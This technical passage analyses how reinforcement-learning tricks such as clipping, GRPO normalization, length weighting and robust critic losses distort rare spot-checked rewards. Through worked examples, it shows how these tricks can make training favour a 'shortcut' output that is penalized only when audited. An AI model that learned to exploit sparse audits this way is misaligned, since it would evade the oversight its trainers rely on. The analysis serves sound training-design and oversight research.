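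*Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) changed only one term in the formula that normalizes the reward. The term estimates the highest score that interactions between chosen items could add. With this change, the average pass rate dropped from 97.8% to 70.4%. The effect depended on the random seed, as two of the three training runs fell below 60% and the third reached 98.5%.

The evidence on bounds is mixed. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a small Llama model on school mathematics with a learned reward and tried five bounds and no bound. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 58% with no clear trend. The run without a bound was among the best, and the run with a bound of 10 was the worst.

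*ConfClip* (2025) found the opposite for a reward weighted by the model's confidence in its answer. Without clipping, the model soon produced only wrong answers, with confidence several orders of magnitude lower than normal, probably because a wrong answer given with low confidence received a smaller penalty. Clipping removed this incentive, which the weighting had created, so the result is weak evidence about rewards without such an incentive.

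Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative comparison on whitening in *Part I*. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics in batches of 1,024 outputs, with and without dividing by the batch's standard deviation. On easy problems the rewards soon became nearly identical, so the standard deviation shrank and the division enlarged the gradients until training became unstable. Leaving the division out made training steadier and more effective. On hard problems, where rewards stayed varied, it made little difference. Rare audits also produce batches of mostly similar rewards, and a tiny standard deviation has the same effect there.

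Their best results came from subtracting each prompt's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from Mistral AI, found no significant difference in performance between normalizing over small batches, normalizing over each prompt's group, and not normalizing.

Earlier results on running scales depend on the task. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that PPO trained a language model in much the same way with and without a running scale. It recommended combining loose reward bounds with other limits on the policy, because the reward model's scores differed too much from human judgments for a few trials to identify the best bound. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020), scaling more than doubled the average reward on three simulated robot tasks, and dividing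 by a constant worked as well as dividing by a running estimate.

None of these experiments used rewards divided by a small audit probability. They show how sensitive training is to the scale of the reward, but the harm to spot-checked rewards follows from the arithmetic above. The finding about constants is the most useful for audits, because scaling rewards by a constant stabilizes training without adding bias.

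### Rewards whose size carries the information

The strongest evidence for clipping comes from training one agent on many tasks. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured gradient sizes across 57 Atari games. Without clipping, typical sizes differed between games by a factor of more than a million, so any single learning rate was far too high for some games and far too low for others. With clipping, they differed by a factor of slightly less than ten thousand. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent on all 57 games at once. Its baseline reached a median of almost 60% of human performance with clipped rewards and close to 0% with unclipped rewards.

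In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) give another reason to limit rewards, arguing that the unlimited range of reward-model scores makes advantages unstable. They replaced the scores with ranks between 0 and 1, which improved writing in most of the domains they tested. Ranking discards the size of each score, but this loses little useful information if the size is mostly noise.

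Clipping happens to work tolerably well in Atari games for a similar reason. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) observes that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, suits the design of many of these games. When van Hasselt and colleagues removed the clipping and rescaled the value network's targets instead, their agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and scored higher. In Time Pilot it learned to shoot the valuable mothership quickly, but the clipped agent earned more points in the long run by shooting everything that moved. The new agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of the 57 games. Clipping was therefore not necessary for stability, and its effect on the score depended on whether the number of rewards was a good substitute for their sum.

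It is a bad substitute when rewards are spot-checked. Only the factor 1/p makes one audited output count for the many that nobody checked, and bounding the reward treats that factor as an outlier. Niu and colleagues' reason for using ranks does not apply either, because the trainer sets p and knows exactly how much of a reward's size comes from it.

A method that balances different rewards can cause the same loss even if every step is linear. verl has an option to normalize each part of the reward separately within a prompt's group before adding the parts, so that a dominant part doesn't outweigh the others. Suppose the program did this in the shortcut example, using exact standard deviations for the whole policy. The automatic score has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the shortcut's lead of 0.5 becomes 2. The spot-checked penalty has a standard deviation of 14.1, so its average of −2 becomes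 −0.14. The shortcut ends up 1.86 ahead, when it should be 1.5 behind. If every output were audited, the same normalization would make the two answers tie. Dividing the parts by different constants changes how much the expert's verdict counts relative to the automatic score.

A trainer can get most of the stability without these losses by dividing the whole reward by one constant chosen in advance. The trainer knows the audit probability and the range of possible verdicts before training, so they can calculate a suitable constant and the largest possible reward. In the shortcut example, dividing by 14 turns the rewards into −14.2, 0.07 and 0.04. The default bound of 10 would still clip the first, so the trainer also has to raise the bound above 14.2 or switch it off.

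## Comparing outputs within a group

Whitening a batch compares each output with every other output in the batch, including answers to much easier prompts. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each output only with other answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a simpler alternative to PPO that uses the average reward of several answers as the baseline instead of training a value network. The method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a benchmark of competition mathematics from 46.8% to 51.7%, and many later methods for training reasoning models build on it.

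A group usually has G = 8 or 16 outputs. An output with reward r has the advantage (r − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. Each token (a word or piece of a word) receives its output's advantage. The program averages the gradients over the tokens of each output, then over the G outputs.

GRPO also caps probability ratios and penalizes the policy for moving away from the original model. The calculations below omit both and assume all outputs have the same length until the discussion of length.

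### One nonzero reward in a group

Suppose that one output in a group has a nonzero reward x and the others have zero. The calculation is the same as for a single audit in a whitened batch, with G in place of the batch size. The mean is x/G and s = |x|·√(G − 1)/G, so the output with the nonzero reward has the advantage

A = sign(x) · √(G − 1).

The size of x cancels. With G = 8, an audited output with a verdict of 1 has a recorded reward of 10 at p = 0.1 and 1,000 at p = 0.001, but its advantage is 2.65 in both cases. The other seven outputs each get −0.38. Some programs divide by G − 1 instead of G when they compute the variance, which gives 2.47 instead of 2.65, but x still cancels.

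This problem is worse for groups than for whole batches because groups are small. A large batch often contains several audited outputs, so the program can still compare their rewards. At p = 0.01, 97% of groups of 8 with any audited outputs have exactly one.

In the audit-only case, an output with verdict v should count as v on average. When audits are rare, GRPO makes it count as roughly p·√(G − 1) times the sign of v. A higher learning rate can offset the factor p if it is the same for every output, but it can't restore the verdicts' magnitudes. In the earlier example, the routine and ambitious solutions are worth 1 and 1.5. After normalization they count in the proportion 1 to 0.3, because the ambitious one earns anything only 30% of the time. Unequal audit probabilities cause a similar loss, because the weights meant to correct for them also cancel.

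### Every penalty becomes a penalty of one

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for a scoring rule meant to discourage language models from making things up. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and declining to answer scores 0. An answer that is right with probability q scores q − λ·(1 − q) on average, so answering is better than declining only when q exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is about 0.82 when λ = 4.5.

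Now suppose the model answers so rarely that a group almost never contains more than one answer. That answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever λ is. The average push toward answering is then proportional to

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1,

which is positive whenever q exceeds 1/2. Every designed penalty acts as a penalty of one. With λ = 4.5, training encourages answers that are right between 50% and 82% of the time, although the scoring rule gives them a negative value.

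The threshold moves only when answers are rarer than about one per group. When they are more common, the normalized update has the right sign, and only its size is wrong. For questions between the two thresholds, training therefore pushes the answer rate down when it is high and up when it is low. The rate settles at around one answer per group, so the group size determines how often the model answers them.

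Che and colleagues confirmed the formula by summing over all possible groups for four penalties between 1 and 9. They also trained a small component that decides whether a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model should answer. When answers were rare, the size of the penalty made no difference at any setting they tried. Quadrupling the group size from 64 to 256 moved the point where the penalty stops mattering by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4. Their experiments on the full model used a leave-one-out baseline instead and concern a separate failure that also involves the KL penalty. Two published methods with good reported results under this scoring rule use λ = 1, where the change has no effect.

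In the audit-only case, unaudited outputs take the place of declined questions. Suppose the expert would give a certain kind of answer a score of 1 in 70% of cases and −4.5 in the rest, so its true value is −0.65. With rare audits and GRPO, it counts as +0.4 (before the common factor), so training reinforces it more than a harmless answer that always gets 0.

### The shortcut in groups of eight

In the mixed case, normalization also enlarges the rewards of groups without an audit. The following calculation applies GRPO to the shortcut example, with G = 8, p = 0.01 and a policy that takes the shortcut half the time. The rewards are again 1 for an unaudited shortcut, −199 for an audited one and 0.5 for careful work. The gradient under full auditing is −0.375.

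Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, a group's update is the sum of its shortcuts' advantages divided by 8.

- About 96% of groups contain no audited shortcut. If k of the outputs are shortcuts, the update is √(k·(8 − k))/8. It is +0.33 with one shortcut and +0.50 with four. Weighted by their probability, these groups add +0.446 to the average.
- About 4% of groups contain one audited shortcut. Its advantage is close to −2.65, and each of the other outputs gets about +0.38. The update is close to −(8 − k)/(8·√7), or −0.19 with four shortcuts. These groups add −0.006.
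- Groups with two or more audited shortcuts add less than −0.001.

The average update is about +0.44, so training moves toward the shortcut. To prevent this, each group with an audit would have to cancel about 25 groups without one. After normalization it can't cancel even one, and a larger penalty would hardly change the result. With groups of 64, the average update is still about +0.34.

Subtracting the mean without dividing by s gives −0.375 · 7/8 = −0.328, so training still moves away from the shortcut.

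Gupta found the same reversal without any audits. In the two-action model mentioned earlier, one action always returns a fixed reward and the other returns 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise. Gupta computed the exact average update for 540 combinations of group size, policy and rewards. When rewards were drawn independently for each output, GRPO's normalization reversed the direction of the average update in 54 combinations, while subtracting the mean alone never reversed it.

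In one case, the safe action always earns a reward of 0.9 and the risky action succeeds 80% of the time. The policy chooses each action half the time. The true gradient is −0.025, so training should make the risky action less likely. The table gives the average normalized update, where a positive number means training makes the risky action more likely.

| Group size | Separate draw for each output | One draw shared by the group |
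|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.150 | +0.150 |
| 8 | +0.112 | +0.278 |
| 16 | +0.006 | +0.290 |
| 32 | −0.060 | +0.295 |
| 64 | −0.079 | +0.298 |

The risky action beats the safe one by 0.1 in four draws out of five and loses by 0.9 in the fifth. In a group with one output of each kind, normalization preserves only which output scored higher. Larger groups contain both successes and failures, so the size of the differences affects the update again and the average update has the correct sign. Rare audits create a more extreme version of the same gamble, so even 64 outputs are too few in the shortcut example.

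The last column shows what happens if software stores the result of the first risky action and reuses it for the rest of the group. Each group then provides only one comparison, so larger groups don't help. The 540 combinations were chosen to study the mechanism, so the share of reversals among them is not an estimate of how often reversals occur in practice.

### Overconfident predictions

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows the effect in a trained language model. The model predicted the probability of a yes-or-no event, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The expected reward is highest when the model predicts the true probability.

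The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. A very simple model chose a prediction between 0.01 and 0.99. Trained with GRPO, it predicted 0.01 for every category with a true probability below 0.5 and 0.99 for every category above it. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.239. Removing the division by the standard deviation reduced the gap to 0.002.

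Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B on real data to predict whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. With four outputs per group, the gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO and a leave-one-out baseline did about as well as GRPO without the division. All four models had similar accuracy when the researchers counted any prediction above 0.5 as a yes, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

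This happens for much the same reason as with a rare penalty. All the outputs in a group are scored against the same outcome. When most predictions are above 0.5 and the event happens, their rewards are similar, so s is small. When it doesn't happen, the most confident predictions lose far more than the others, so s is large. Dividing by s therefore reduces the influence of the groups that penalize overconfidence. The imbalance grows as the predictions become more extreme.

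### When the division does little harm

Most GRPO training uses right-or-wrong rewards, and with these there is a good argument for dividing by the group's standard deviation. GradAlign, by Yang and colleagues, explains why the division keeps the direction of the expected gradient for a single prompt. Let q be the probability of a right answer. The average of ∇log π is ∇q/q over right answers and −∇q/(1 − q) over wrong ones, so both averages lie along ∇q. Every group with both right and wrong answers gives the right ones a positive advantage and the wrong ones a negative advantage. The average update of every such group is therefore a positive multiple of ∇q.

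The multiple depends on the prompt. Bay and Yearick show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) that in large groups it approaches 1/√(q·(1 − q)), where q is the model's success rate on the prompt. This is smallest for prompts that the model gets right half the time. In large groups, a prompt with a 5% success rate gets 2.3 times as much weight as one with 50%. In groups of 8, the harder prompt gets only about 1.3 times as much, because most of its groups contain no right answer. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved the success rate on the hardest ones, but training without the division stalled on them. A trainer who cares most about hard prompts may prefer this weighting, even though it no longer maximizes the average success rate.

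*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another distortion, which arises even without the division. The analysis covers only mixed groups, because unanimous ones produce no update. When the model usually gets a prompt wrong, a mixed group has more right answers than average, so its mean is too high and its right answers get too little credit. If the success rate is 5% and G is 8, a right answer should have an advantage of 0.95, but the mean of a mixed group is at least 1/8, so the advantage can't exceed 0.875. For easy prompts, the mean is too low and wrong answers get too small a penalty.

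Reweighting advantages according to the model's recent success rate, to correct for this bias, raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 49.6% to 52.5% for Qwen3-8B. These gains are weak evidence that the bias itself does harm. When the average includes the unanimous groups, the error in the advantages disappears, and the expected gradient without the division again points in the right direction. The reweighting may instead have helped by giving hard prompts more influence.

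The defence also applies to spot-checked rewards that take only two values, which requires verdicts of 1 or 0 and the same p for every output. Rare audits then remove most of the differences in weight between prompts. For G = 8 and p = 0.01, the average update is about 0.026 times ∇q, whether the prompt is hard or easy. The trainer can compensate for the small update by raising the learning rate, but this also increases the noise.

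The proof fails when rewards can take more than two values. Yang and colleagues give a counterexample with three actions that a policy chooses equally often, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The average reward is 4/3, so the middle action is worse than average. The true gradient for the three actions' parameters is (−4, −1, 5)/9, and following it makes the middle action less likely. In groups of two, the normalized update depends only on which action has the higher reward. The middle action has the higher reward as often as the lower one, so its parameter doesn't change on average. The average update is (−2, 0, 2)/9, which isn't a multiple of the true gradient, so changing the learning rate can't correct it.

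A spot-checked reward has three possible values when the expert gives both good and bad verdicts, because unaudited outputs get zero. If the verdicts are 1 and −1 and audits are rare, there is little bias, because both verdicts should have magnitude 1. If bad verdicts are larger in magnitude than good ones, the threshold moves as it does in the scoring rule with λ. Adding a dense reward creates more possible values.

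### Long and short outputs

The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so ∇log π for the whole output is a sum with one term per token. The true policy gradient multiplies each term by the output's full advantage, but GRPO first divides the advantage by the number of tokens in the output. For a caught shortcut with an advantage of −2.65, each term is multiplied by −0.013 if the output has 200 tokens and by −0.0013 if it has 2,000.

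Dividing by length can favor short or long outputs, depending on the sign of the advantage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, warns that the division may favor short outputs, which happens when the advantage is positive. When the advantage is negative, the division favors long outputs, because it discourages long bad outputs less than short ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this second effect may partly explain why the outputs of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, kept getting longer during training. It also found the same division in several open-source versions of PPO, some older than GRPO.

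Unlike dividing by s, dividing by an output's length adds no further distortion when audits are rare. The length doesn't depend on whether the expert audits the output, and the division is linear in the reward, so it preserves the average over audits. However, dividing by length distorts the update even when the expert audits every output.

Two revisions of GRPO treat length differently. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the output's length and drops the division by the standard deviation. *DAPO* (2025) keeps that division and replaces the output's length with the total number of tokens in the group. The table shows the weight each method gives to one token of an audited output, before multiplying by the advantage. The group contains the audited output and seven others of 200 tokens each,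 and Dr. GRPO's constant is 4,000.

| Method | Audited output has 200 tokens | Audited output has 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1/1,600 | 1/16,000 |
| DAPO | 1/1,600 | 1/3,400 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1/32,000 | 1/32,000 |

DAPO gives all tokens in the same group equal weight. As *HISPO* (2026) points out, this gives outputs of above-average length more total weight than in GRPO, and shorter ones less. But a long output also increases the total token count that DAPO divides by, so in the example its tokens still get less than half the weight of tokens from a short output in another group. Only dividing by the constant makes the weights independent of length.

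### Dropping the standard deviation

Because Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, its expected gradient keeps the right direction and preserves both the size of the verdict and the factor 1/p. The change seems to do little harm on ordinary tasks. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on school mathematics for 80 steps. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy, and two runs of Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%. The difference is about as large as the variation between runs. Since answers were only marked right or wrong, a small difference is expected in theory anyway, and the experiment provides little evidence about rewards of very different sizes.

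Rare audits add noise. In a group with four shortcuts, one of them audited, subtracting the mean gives the audited shortcut an advantage of −174.75, the three unaudited shortcuts +25.25 each, and careful work +24.75. This group therefore pushes the policy slightly harder toward its unaudited shortcuts than toward careful work. The errors cancel over many groups, but a single step can be far off.

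Subtracting the mean is safe only if each output's expected reward depends on that output alone. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, study rewards that break this condition, such as a bonus for differing from the other answers. In a group of two, either both answers get the bonus or neither does, so subtracting the mean cancels it. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of human opinion on survey questions, using groups of two and subtracting only the mean. The squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49 because the model settled on the majority answer. A corrected estimator, which credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward, reduced the error to 0.08. An expert who graded audited outputs by comparing them with the rest of their group would create the same problem.

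### Discarding groups without a contrast

DAPO also uses dynamic sampling, which keeps a group only if it contains at least one right and one wrong answer, and samples more prompts until the batch is full. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains that this removes unanimous groups, whose answers are all right or all wrong, because they have no gradient and so shrink the batch's total gradient and make it more sensitive to noise. Bay and Yearick estimate from the success rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of 8 would be unanimous.

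In the audit-only case, a program could apply the same filter by discarding every group whose recorded rewards are all zero. At p = 0.01, only 7.7% of groups of 8 contain an audit, so even if every verdict is 1, the policy would have to generate about 13 groups for each one the program keeps, or about 125 at p = 0.001. The filter doesn't save the expert any time, since every group it keeps contains at least one audit.

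The filter also does not correct the bias. Che and colleagues prove that discarding groups with no gradient does not alter the expected change per sampled output, apart from the KL penalty. The program takes fewer and larger steps in the same average direction. In the mixed case the filter would remove almost nothing, because a group with both shortcuts and careful work has unequal rewards even when the expert audits none of it. These groups produced the average of +0.44.

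## Value networks trained on rare large rewards

PPO gets its baseline from a second neural network instead of from a group of answers. This value network, or critic, takes s_t, the prompt and the tokens before token t, as input and outputs V(s_t), a prediction of the reward still to come. According to *VinePPO* (2024), trainers usually start from a copy of the initial policy or the reward model and replace its output layer with one that gives a single number.

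The program trains the critic by reducing the average of (V(s_t) − R)², where R is the final reward the output received. In the simplest version, the advantage of token t is R − V(s_t). If the critic predicts 0.3 for a half-written answer that later receives a reward of 1, the next token has an advantage of 0.7.

### When a wrong critic does no harm

A critic can be badly wrong without biasing this simple advantage, for the same reason that other independent baselines add no bias. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves this for sequences of actions, where the baseline may depend on anything that came before the current action. For a language model, each token is an action and V(s_t) depends only on the text before it, so even a critic that always predicted 0, or 50, would give the right gradient on average.

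When audits are rare, even a perfect critic hardly reduces the noise. If the verdict is 1 and p = 0.01, the average squared advantage with a baseline of b is 99 + (1 − b)². Raising b from 0 to the correct value of 1 lowers this from 100 to 99. The remaining 99 comes from the random choice of outputs to audit, which no critic can predict from the text.

The proof fails if the program fits the critic to a batch before using it to compute that batch's advantages. A critic that had memorized the batch would make every advantage zero, including those of the few audited outputs. Schulman and colleagues therefore update the policy before fitting the critic.

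### Where the critic's error enters

Many programs replace part of R with the critic's predictions for later points in the same output, a practice called bootstrapping. The usual method is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced to reduce noise. It starts from the one-step errors

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward for token t, here zero for every token except the last. The advantage is then

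A_t = δ_t + λ·δ_{t+1} + λ²·δ_{t+2} + …,

with λ between 0 and 1. (The general formula also discounts later rewards, but language-model training usually leaves this out.) If n tokens follow token t, the sum expands to

A_t = λⁿ·R + (1 − λ)·[V(s_{t+1}) + λ·V(s_{t+2}) + … + λⁿ⁻¹·V(s_{t+n})] − V(s_t).

At λ = 1 the middle term disappears and the advantage is R − V(s_t) again. At smaller values, later predictions receive 1 − λⁿ of the weight. Token t is part of the text these predictions are based on, so their errors do not cancel. If the critic is off by e(s), the expected advantage is off by the average of (1 − λ)·[e(s_{t+1}) + λ·e(s_{t+2}) + …]. The error in V(s_t) still does not affect the expected gradient.

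A common setting is λ = 0.95. *VAPO* (2025), a report on a training method from ByteDance, points out that 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006. A token 100 places before the end therefore gets about 0.6% of its signal from the reward and the rest from the critic.

In the shortcut example, suppose the first token commits the policy to the shortcut or to careful work, and 100 more tokens follow. The correct values are −1 and 0.5. A critic that ignored the rare penalties would predict 1 for the shortcut. Leaving out V(s_t), which is the same for both choices, the expected advantages are

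- shortcut: 0.006 · (−1) + 0.994 · 1 = 0.99
- careful work: 0.006 · 0.5 + 0.994 · 0.5 = 0.5

Training now favors the shortcut, although the rewards are unbiased. With this critic, λ would have to exceed 0.986 to restore the correct order.

Bootstrapping is very useful, but only if the critic has learned the mean reward. If the critic predicts −1 for the shortcut, the first token of every shortcut gets a correction, whether or not the expert audits that output. Because the critic has averaged over earlier audits, the noise that audits add to that token's advantage falls from a standard deviation of 19.9 to 0.12.

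### Mean, median and the Huber loss

Minimizing the average squared error gives the mean, which is the right target for a spot-checked reward. Minimizing the average absolute error instead gives the median. If p is below one half, more than half of the spot-checked rewards are zero, so the median is zero whatever the verdict.

The Huber loss lies between the two. It squares errors up to a threshold τ and grows in a straight line beyond it, so an outlier pulls on the prediction no harder than an error of size τ would. For a verdict of 1, the pulls from audited and unaudited outputs balance when (1 − p)·V = p·τ, which gives

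V = p·τ/(1 − p),

as long as τ is no larger than 1/p − 1. With p = 0.01 and τ = 1, the critic predicts 0.01 instead of 1. It recovers the mean only when τ reaches 99.

*Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (Patterson, Liao and White, 2022) distinguishes two ways of using the Huber function. Applying it to the average error in each state keeps the correct solution if the critic can store a separate value for every state. Most software instead applies it to each sampled error, which gives the result above.

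*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) reports results from more than 250,000 agents trained on five simulated robot tasks. The Huber loss did worse than squared error on all five, at every threshold tried. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports that absolute and Huber losses stall learning. Neither study used audits, so these results are consistent with the calculation but do not test it.

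### PPO's clipped value loss

PPO software often limits how far the critic can move in one update. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found this step in the standard code but not in the paper that introduced PPO. For a target y, the loss is the larger of

(V − y)² and (V_clip − y)²,

where V_clip is the current prediction V, kept within ε of the prediction before the update. Once V has moved more than ε toward the target, the second term is larger. That term no longer changes with V, so the gradient is zero.

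*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that ε is an absolute distance in units of value. An ε of 0.2 is 20% of a target of 1 but 0.2% of a target of 100.

Suppose the program makes four passes over each batch, and each pass moves a prediction 1% of the way to its target. Starting from 0, the first pass on an audited output with a target of 100 raises the prediction to 1, which is past the limit of 0.2, so the other three passes do nothing. An unaudited output has a target of 0 and moves the prediction so little that all four passes take effect. If each update uses one output per prompt, the prediction settles at an average of about 0.26 instead of the true mean of 1. Steps about 20 times smaller would stay within the limit and preserve the mean, but the critic would learn about 20 times more slowly.

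The evidence that value clipping helps is weak even with ordinary rewards. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it hurt performance at every threshold. Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four implementation details on two simulated robots. They reported that reward scaling, initialization and a falling learning rate each mattered significantly, but did not list value clipping.

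*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020) found that value clipping helped on some StarCraft maps and suggested that it may be useful when the critic is very noisy. Rare audits also make the critic noisy, but in that case clipping removes much of the signal along with the noise. In language models, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* found that value clipping worked with reward scaling but conflicted with advantage normalization.

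### Compressing the targets

Large targets produce large gradients under squared error, and Hafner and colleagues warn that training can diverge. One remedy is to train the critic on compressed targets and reverse the compression when reading its predictions. Hafner and colleagues compress with symlog, which replaces x with sign(x)·ln(|x| + 1).

If the target is 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, a critic trained on targets compressed with ln(1 + x) learns the average of the compressed values, 0.01 · ln(101) ≈ 0.046. Reversing the compression gives e^0.046 − 1, or about 0.05, although the mean target is 1. If the target is 1,000 with probability 0.001, the mean is still 1, but the critic's estimate falls to about 0.007.

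*Observe and Look Further* (2018) uses a gentler function based on the square root, which recovers 0.21 at p = 0.01. This kind of compression became the main way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari games, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

The table gives the value each method would learn at p = 0.01 with unlimited data. The first column is for an output with a verdict of 1 in the audit-only case, and the second is for the shortcut in the mixed case.

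| Training loss | Verdict of 1 (correct value 1) | Shortcut (correct value −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | −1 |
| Absolute error | 0 | 1 |
| Huber loss, τ = 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Squared error on symlog targets | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Squared error on square-root targets | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Careful work always earns 0.5, so every method learns its value correctly. All of them except plain squared error rank the shortcut above it.

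Log compression is still in use. *Horizon Imagination* (2026) trains its critic by regression on symlog targets and reports robust results with both dense and sparse rewards. This need not conflict with the table, because a sparse reward may be easy to predict from the current state. The targets for that state then vary little, and the logarithm adds little bias. Audits are random by design, so the targets vary widely no matter how much information the critic has.

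### Rescaling that keeps the mean

PopArt, which van Hasselt and colleagues used instead of reward clipping in Atari games, makes large targets manageable using only linear steps. It tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets, trains the network on (y − μ)/σ, and converts the network's output back by multiplying by σ and adding μ. Minimizing squared error on the normalized targets trains the network to predict their mean, which the conversion turns into the mean of the original targets.

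Changing σ would normally change every prediction. In the shortcut example, σ rises from 0.25 before any penalties to about 14, so a prediction's distance from μ would grow about 56-fold. PopArt prevents this by multiplying the last layer's weights by σ_old/σ_new and adjusting its constant term, which keeps the predictions exactly the same until the network trains on new data.

The order of the steps matters here, as it does for running reward scales. Van Hasselt and colleagues update the scale σ before training on a new target, while *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* trains first and updates σ afterwards, so the scale it trains with comes only from earlier data. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalizing the critic's targets was crucial on two robot tasks, slightly useful on two and harmful on one.

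Categorical critics divide the range of possible values into bins, predict a probability for each bin, and output the probability-weighted average of the bin values. In the two-hot version that Hafner and colleagues use for random targets, each target is represented by weights on the two nearest bins, chosen so that the weighted average of the bin values equals the target. The best prediction for each bin is its average weight across the targets, so the critic's output is then the mean of the targets. The size of the gradient does not depend on the size of the target, so a reward of 100 causes no larger a step than a reward of 1.

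The range of the bins has to include 1/p, the size of a reward that occurs with probability p. When p is 0.01, the reward is 100. If the bins stop at 1, the program must treat a target of 100 as 1, and the mean falls from 1 to 0.01. The predicted probabilities also have to be precise, because an error of 0.1 percentage points in the probability of the bin at 100 changes the predicted value by 0.1.

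A variant called HL-Gauss spreads each target over neighboring bins in a bell curve. This roughly preserves the mean in the middle of the range but not at its edges, where the program cuts off half of the curve. With 101 bins between 0 and 100 and a standard deviation of three quarters of a bin, a target of 0 becomes a distribution with a mean of about 0.7. Because many targets are 0, the critic predicts about 1.7 instead of 1. Extending the bins a little below 0 and above 100 removes most of this error.

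### Critics for language models

Critics fell out of favor for reasoning models partly because PPO often failed on long outputs. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) traces these failures to two errors in the critic. First, trainers often initialize the critic from a reward model, which gives unfinished text low scores. The critic's predictions then rise as an output goes on, so early tokens get advantages that are too high and the policy learns to write less. Second, when the critic's targets are computed with λ = 0.95, the final reward hardly affects the targets for early tokens.

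The VC-PPO method first trains the critic on outputs from a fixed policy. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and keeps a smaller λ for the policy. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 29.4% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
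| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

Both changes suit spot-checked rewards. Setting λ = 1 makes the critic's target the reward itself, whose mean is correct. Pretraining allows time for audits to accumulate in the critic's training data, which matters because estimating the shortcut's value with a standard error of 0.5 at p = 0.01 takes about 1,600 shortcuts, of which the expert audits about 16.

The best λ for the policy is less clear. Yuan and colleagues reached 41.9% with 0.99 and 29.4% with 1. However, a smaller λ avoids adding bias only if the critic is accurate, as Schulman and colleagues' condition requires. Yuan and colleagues argue that it adds no bias with any critic, but their derivation removes only V(s_t) and leaves the later predictions in place.

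*VAPO* builds on VC-PPO and sets the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(α·l) for an output of l tokens, where α is a constant. The reward's weight at the first token is then about e^(−1/α) for any long output. The method scored 60.4 on AIME 2024, more than 10 points above DAPO. However, it combined several changes, so the score does not isolate the critic's effect.

*Start Classifying* (2026) changed only the critic's loss. On five sets of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 15.9% with squared error, 17.6% with two-hot targets and 18.7% with HL-Gauss. The HL-Gauss critic also predicted success more accurately, especially for partial answers that were likely to fail. These runs used λ = 1 for the policy, so the critic's errors could not bias the raw expected gradient. The gains probably came from lower noise or from later steps such as clipping. They may not carry over to rare audits,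 where the choice of outputs to audit causes most of the noise.

All of these experiments scored every output, usually as right or wrong. Their rewards were sparse because they came only at the end of an output, and no experiment had a target near 100.

Two later methods change the critic's role. *VIMPO* (2026) has no separate critic and derives values from how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. It still outperformed GRPO when rewards were noisy. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) freezes a trained critic, calibrates its predictions and uses them as the only reward. A critic trained on audits could score every output without further work from the expert, but any errors in its predictions would become errors in the reward.

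## The cap that PPO places on each sample

Sampling outputs from a language model is slow, so most programs take several gradient steps on each batch before they sample a new one. The policy changes with every step, so the batch gradually becomes less representative of what the policy would produce. PPO limits this mismatch by capping how far each sample can move the policy.

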